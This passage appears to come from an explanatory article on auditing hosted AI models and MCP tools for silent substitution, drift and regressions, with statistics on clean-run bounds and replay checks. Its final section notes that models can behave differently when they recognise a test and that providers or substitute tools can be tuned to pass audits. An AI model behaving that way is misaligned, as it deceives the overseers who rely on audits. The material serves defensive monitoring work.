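| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

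The last two rows show the same older model from different suppliers, so how a supplier runs a model can determine whether the test works. Doubling the number of requests didn't help in the 0% case.

Across 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. That is low for one audit, but if audits were independent, a firm that audited the endpoint with the highest rate every week would have a 98% chance (1 − 0.931^52) of at least one false alarm in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a second audit before anyone accuses the provider.

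An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges, but the auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so Claude and GPT-6 can't be audited this way. Methods that use the provider's reported word probabilities don't work on every model either, because GPT-6 Astra's provider doesn't report them.

Auditors also have to decide what counts as a different model. *AgentProv* (2026) compares models by which tools they choose instead of how they word their answers. It accepted seven of nine real endpoints, while one test based on wording accepted one and another accepted two. Some of the providers had added hidden instructions that changed the wording but apparently not the choice of tools. Nobody outside the providers knows which endpoints were genuine, so these counts don't show which test is more accurate. A change in style might be acceptable in an agent that pays invoices, but not to a developer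 who was promised the unmodified model.

### Replaying old questions to MCP tools

Remote tools are often easier to test than models because many give exactly the same answer every time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, use this to check whether a tool still behaves as it did when the user approved it:

1. At approval, the client sends the tool up to 512 valid test inputs and saves the answers.
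2. Before a later use, it secretly picks some of those inputs and sends them again.
3. It removes details that are expected to vary, such as timestamps, and puts the rest in a standard order.
4. It scores the difference between the old and new answers from 0 to 1.
5. If the average difference is too large, it refuses the tool.

The researchers also sent the same saved questions to 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools' answers changed by more than their normal variation, although every recorded server version stayed the same. Three were weather tools, whose answers are supposed to change. Another three changed when the researchers reinstalled the same versions of their servers, because the installer could choose a different version of a library the servers used. The seventh, which recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, had a difference score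 of 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55. The researchers traced this change to the service behind the tool but couldn't identify the cause.

None of the seven changes was evidence of malice. One of the researchers' automatic checks, run on the saved answers, rejected only three of the seven tools. For three of the four it missed, the researchers had recorded only one question, which was too few for a conclusive result.

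One experiment tested how an agent was affected when four servers were replaced with copies that had the same descriptions but sometimes returned wrong values. The agent ran 16 tasks, and its calls were then repeated on the original servers to see which answers were wrong.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that could be compared | 1,476 | 1,159 |
| Calls with a wrong answer | 93 (6.3%) | 20 (1.7%) |
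| Tasks that received a wrong answer | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |
| Task success under the benchmark's scoring | 100% | 100% |

The agent scored 100% either way, so the bookkeeper couldn't have noticed the problem from completed tasks. With the original servers in place, the check refused nothing.

All 20 remaining wrong answers came from two tools. One calculated a property of a table of numbers that the user had stored earlier. The test questions named tables that didn't exist, so the original and the altered tool both returned an error. The other converted units in batches. The program that wrote its test questions could produce only seven different ones, and none used the altered conversions. Asking either tool the same questions more often would not have helped.

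The check needed 126,428 test calls across the 16 tasks. A stricter version, which counted any difference as a mismatch, needed only 8,412 and left wrong answers in eight tasks. That version suits a currency converter with fixed rates better than a search tool whose results vary. Neither version would detect a tool that gave the right answer while secretly copying the data elsewhere, as postmark-mcp did.

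### What 300 clean runs prove

The bookkeeper's limit of about 1% after 300 clean invoices, at 95% confidence, is one case of a general rule. For n clean runs, set the chance of a completely clean series to 5% and solve for the failure rate p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

Thirty clean runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000. The same calculation applies to audits. *KBF* correctly accepted all 16 genuine models, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%.

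The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular invoice reader is good. If a firm tries 20 readers that each fail 1% of the time, about one will process 300 invoices without an error. A firm that chose that reader for its perfect record would have learned almost nothing about it. A 1% failure rate may also be too high, since it would mean 30 wrong payments among 3,000 invoices.

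In practice, the runs are often not independent. If all 300 invoices came from three suppliers, the runs mostly tested three layouts. Claude's routing fault also made runs dependent, because a customer whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next ones sent there too. One firm could have seen 300 clean answers while another got several bad ones in a row.

The bound also fails if somebody chooses the inputs. An attacker who finds the one invoice in a million that makes the reader return a false bank account number can send it every day.

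### Testing again after an update

An update can make all of this evidence inapplicable. Even after 300 clean runs of the old version, a new version could swap two digits in every account number. The bookkeeper may reasonably expect most of the old behaviour to continue, but that expectation depends on what the developer changed and how carefully, which the runs didn't measure.

The 300 invoices and their correct answers can still be used to test the new version. If it gets them all right, the 1% bound applies again, as long as the developer hasn't tuned the software to those invoices and they resemble the ones arriving now.

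If the firm doesn't know the correct answers to a new batch, it can run both versions and compare them. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree. Suppose the firm has 95% confidence that the old version fails on less than 1% of invoices. If the two versions agree on all 300 invoices in a new batch, the firm can also have 95% confidence that they disagree on less than 1%. It then has at least 90% confidence that the new version fails on less than 2%. With a hosted model, the firm has to run this comparison before the provider retires the old version.

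*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a rule for agents that a firm monitors against a record of normal behaviour. When the provider releases a new model version, the firm suspends the agent, discards the old record and tests the agent again before using it, with no exceptions for the most important agents. The rule prevents the firm from comparing a new model with an outdated record, but it could stop invoice payments at a bad time. The faults in Claude's servers also wouldn't have triggered it, because Anthropic hadn't released a new version.

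### Half a point per release

Regular testing has the same weakness as repeated approval of tool definitions if the firm compares each release only with the one before. If the invoice reader started at 97% accuracy and lost half a percentage point with every release, an alarm set for a drop of two points or more would never go off.

| Release | Accuracy | Change from previous release | Change from the original |
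|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | — | — |
| 1 | 96.5% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 95.0% | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| 20 | 87.0% | −0.5 | −10.0 |

An alarm that compares each release with the original goes off at the fourth release, while one that compares each release with the previous one never goes off, even though the reader has lost ten points by the twentieth.

These figures assume perfect measurement. If the firm tests each release on 300 new invoices and two releases are both 97% accurate, the newer one will still score at least two points lower about 9% of the time by chance. Detecting a half-point loss would take thousands of invoices per release. But a ten-point loss is several times larger than the random variation in a 300-invoice test, so comparing each release with the original lets drift build up until it is large enough to measure. Using the same invoices each time also reduces the random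 variation.

A fixed reference becomes outdated as tax forms change, and a reader that handles this year's forms correctly may score badly on it. The firm can add new invoices, but it should keep the original set and its results so that nobody can lower the standard a little with every release.

The test also has to resemble real work, because a model can behave differently when it treats an input as a test, and a provider can exploit this. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a provider can fine-tune a weaker model to pass the audits meant to identify it. *ProbeID* found that a substitute tool prepared for a fixed set of questions could pass every time, however many questions there were. If the client picks its questions secretly and the substitute answers 90% of all possible inputs correctly, the chance that 32 questions reveal at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9^32,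 or about 97%. But the tools in that study weren't designed to distinguish test questions from ordinary requests. The bookkeeper can make tests harder to recognise by mixing invoices the firm has already checked and paid into the day's normal work, with payment disabled for those copies.
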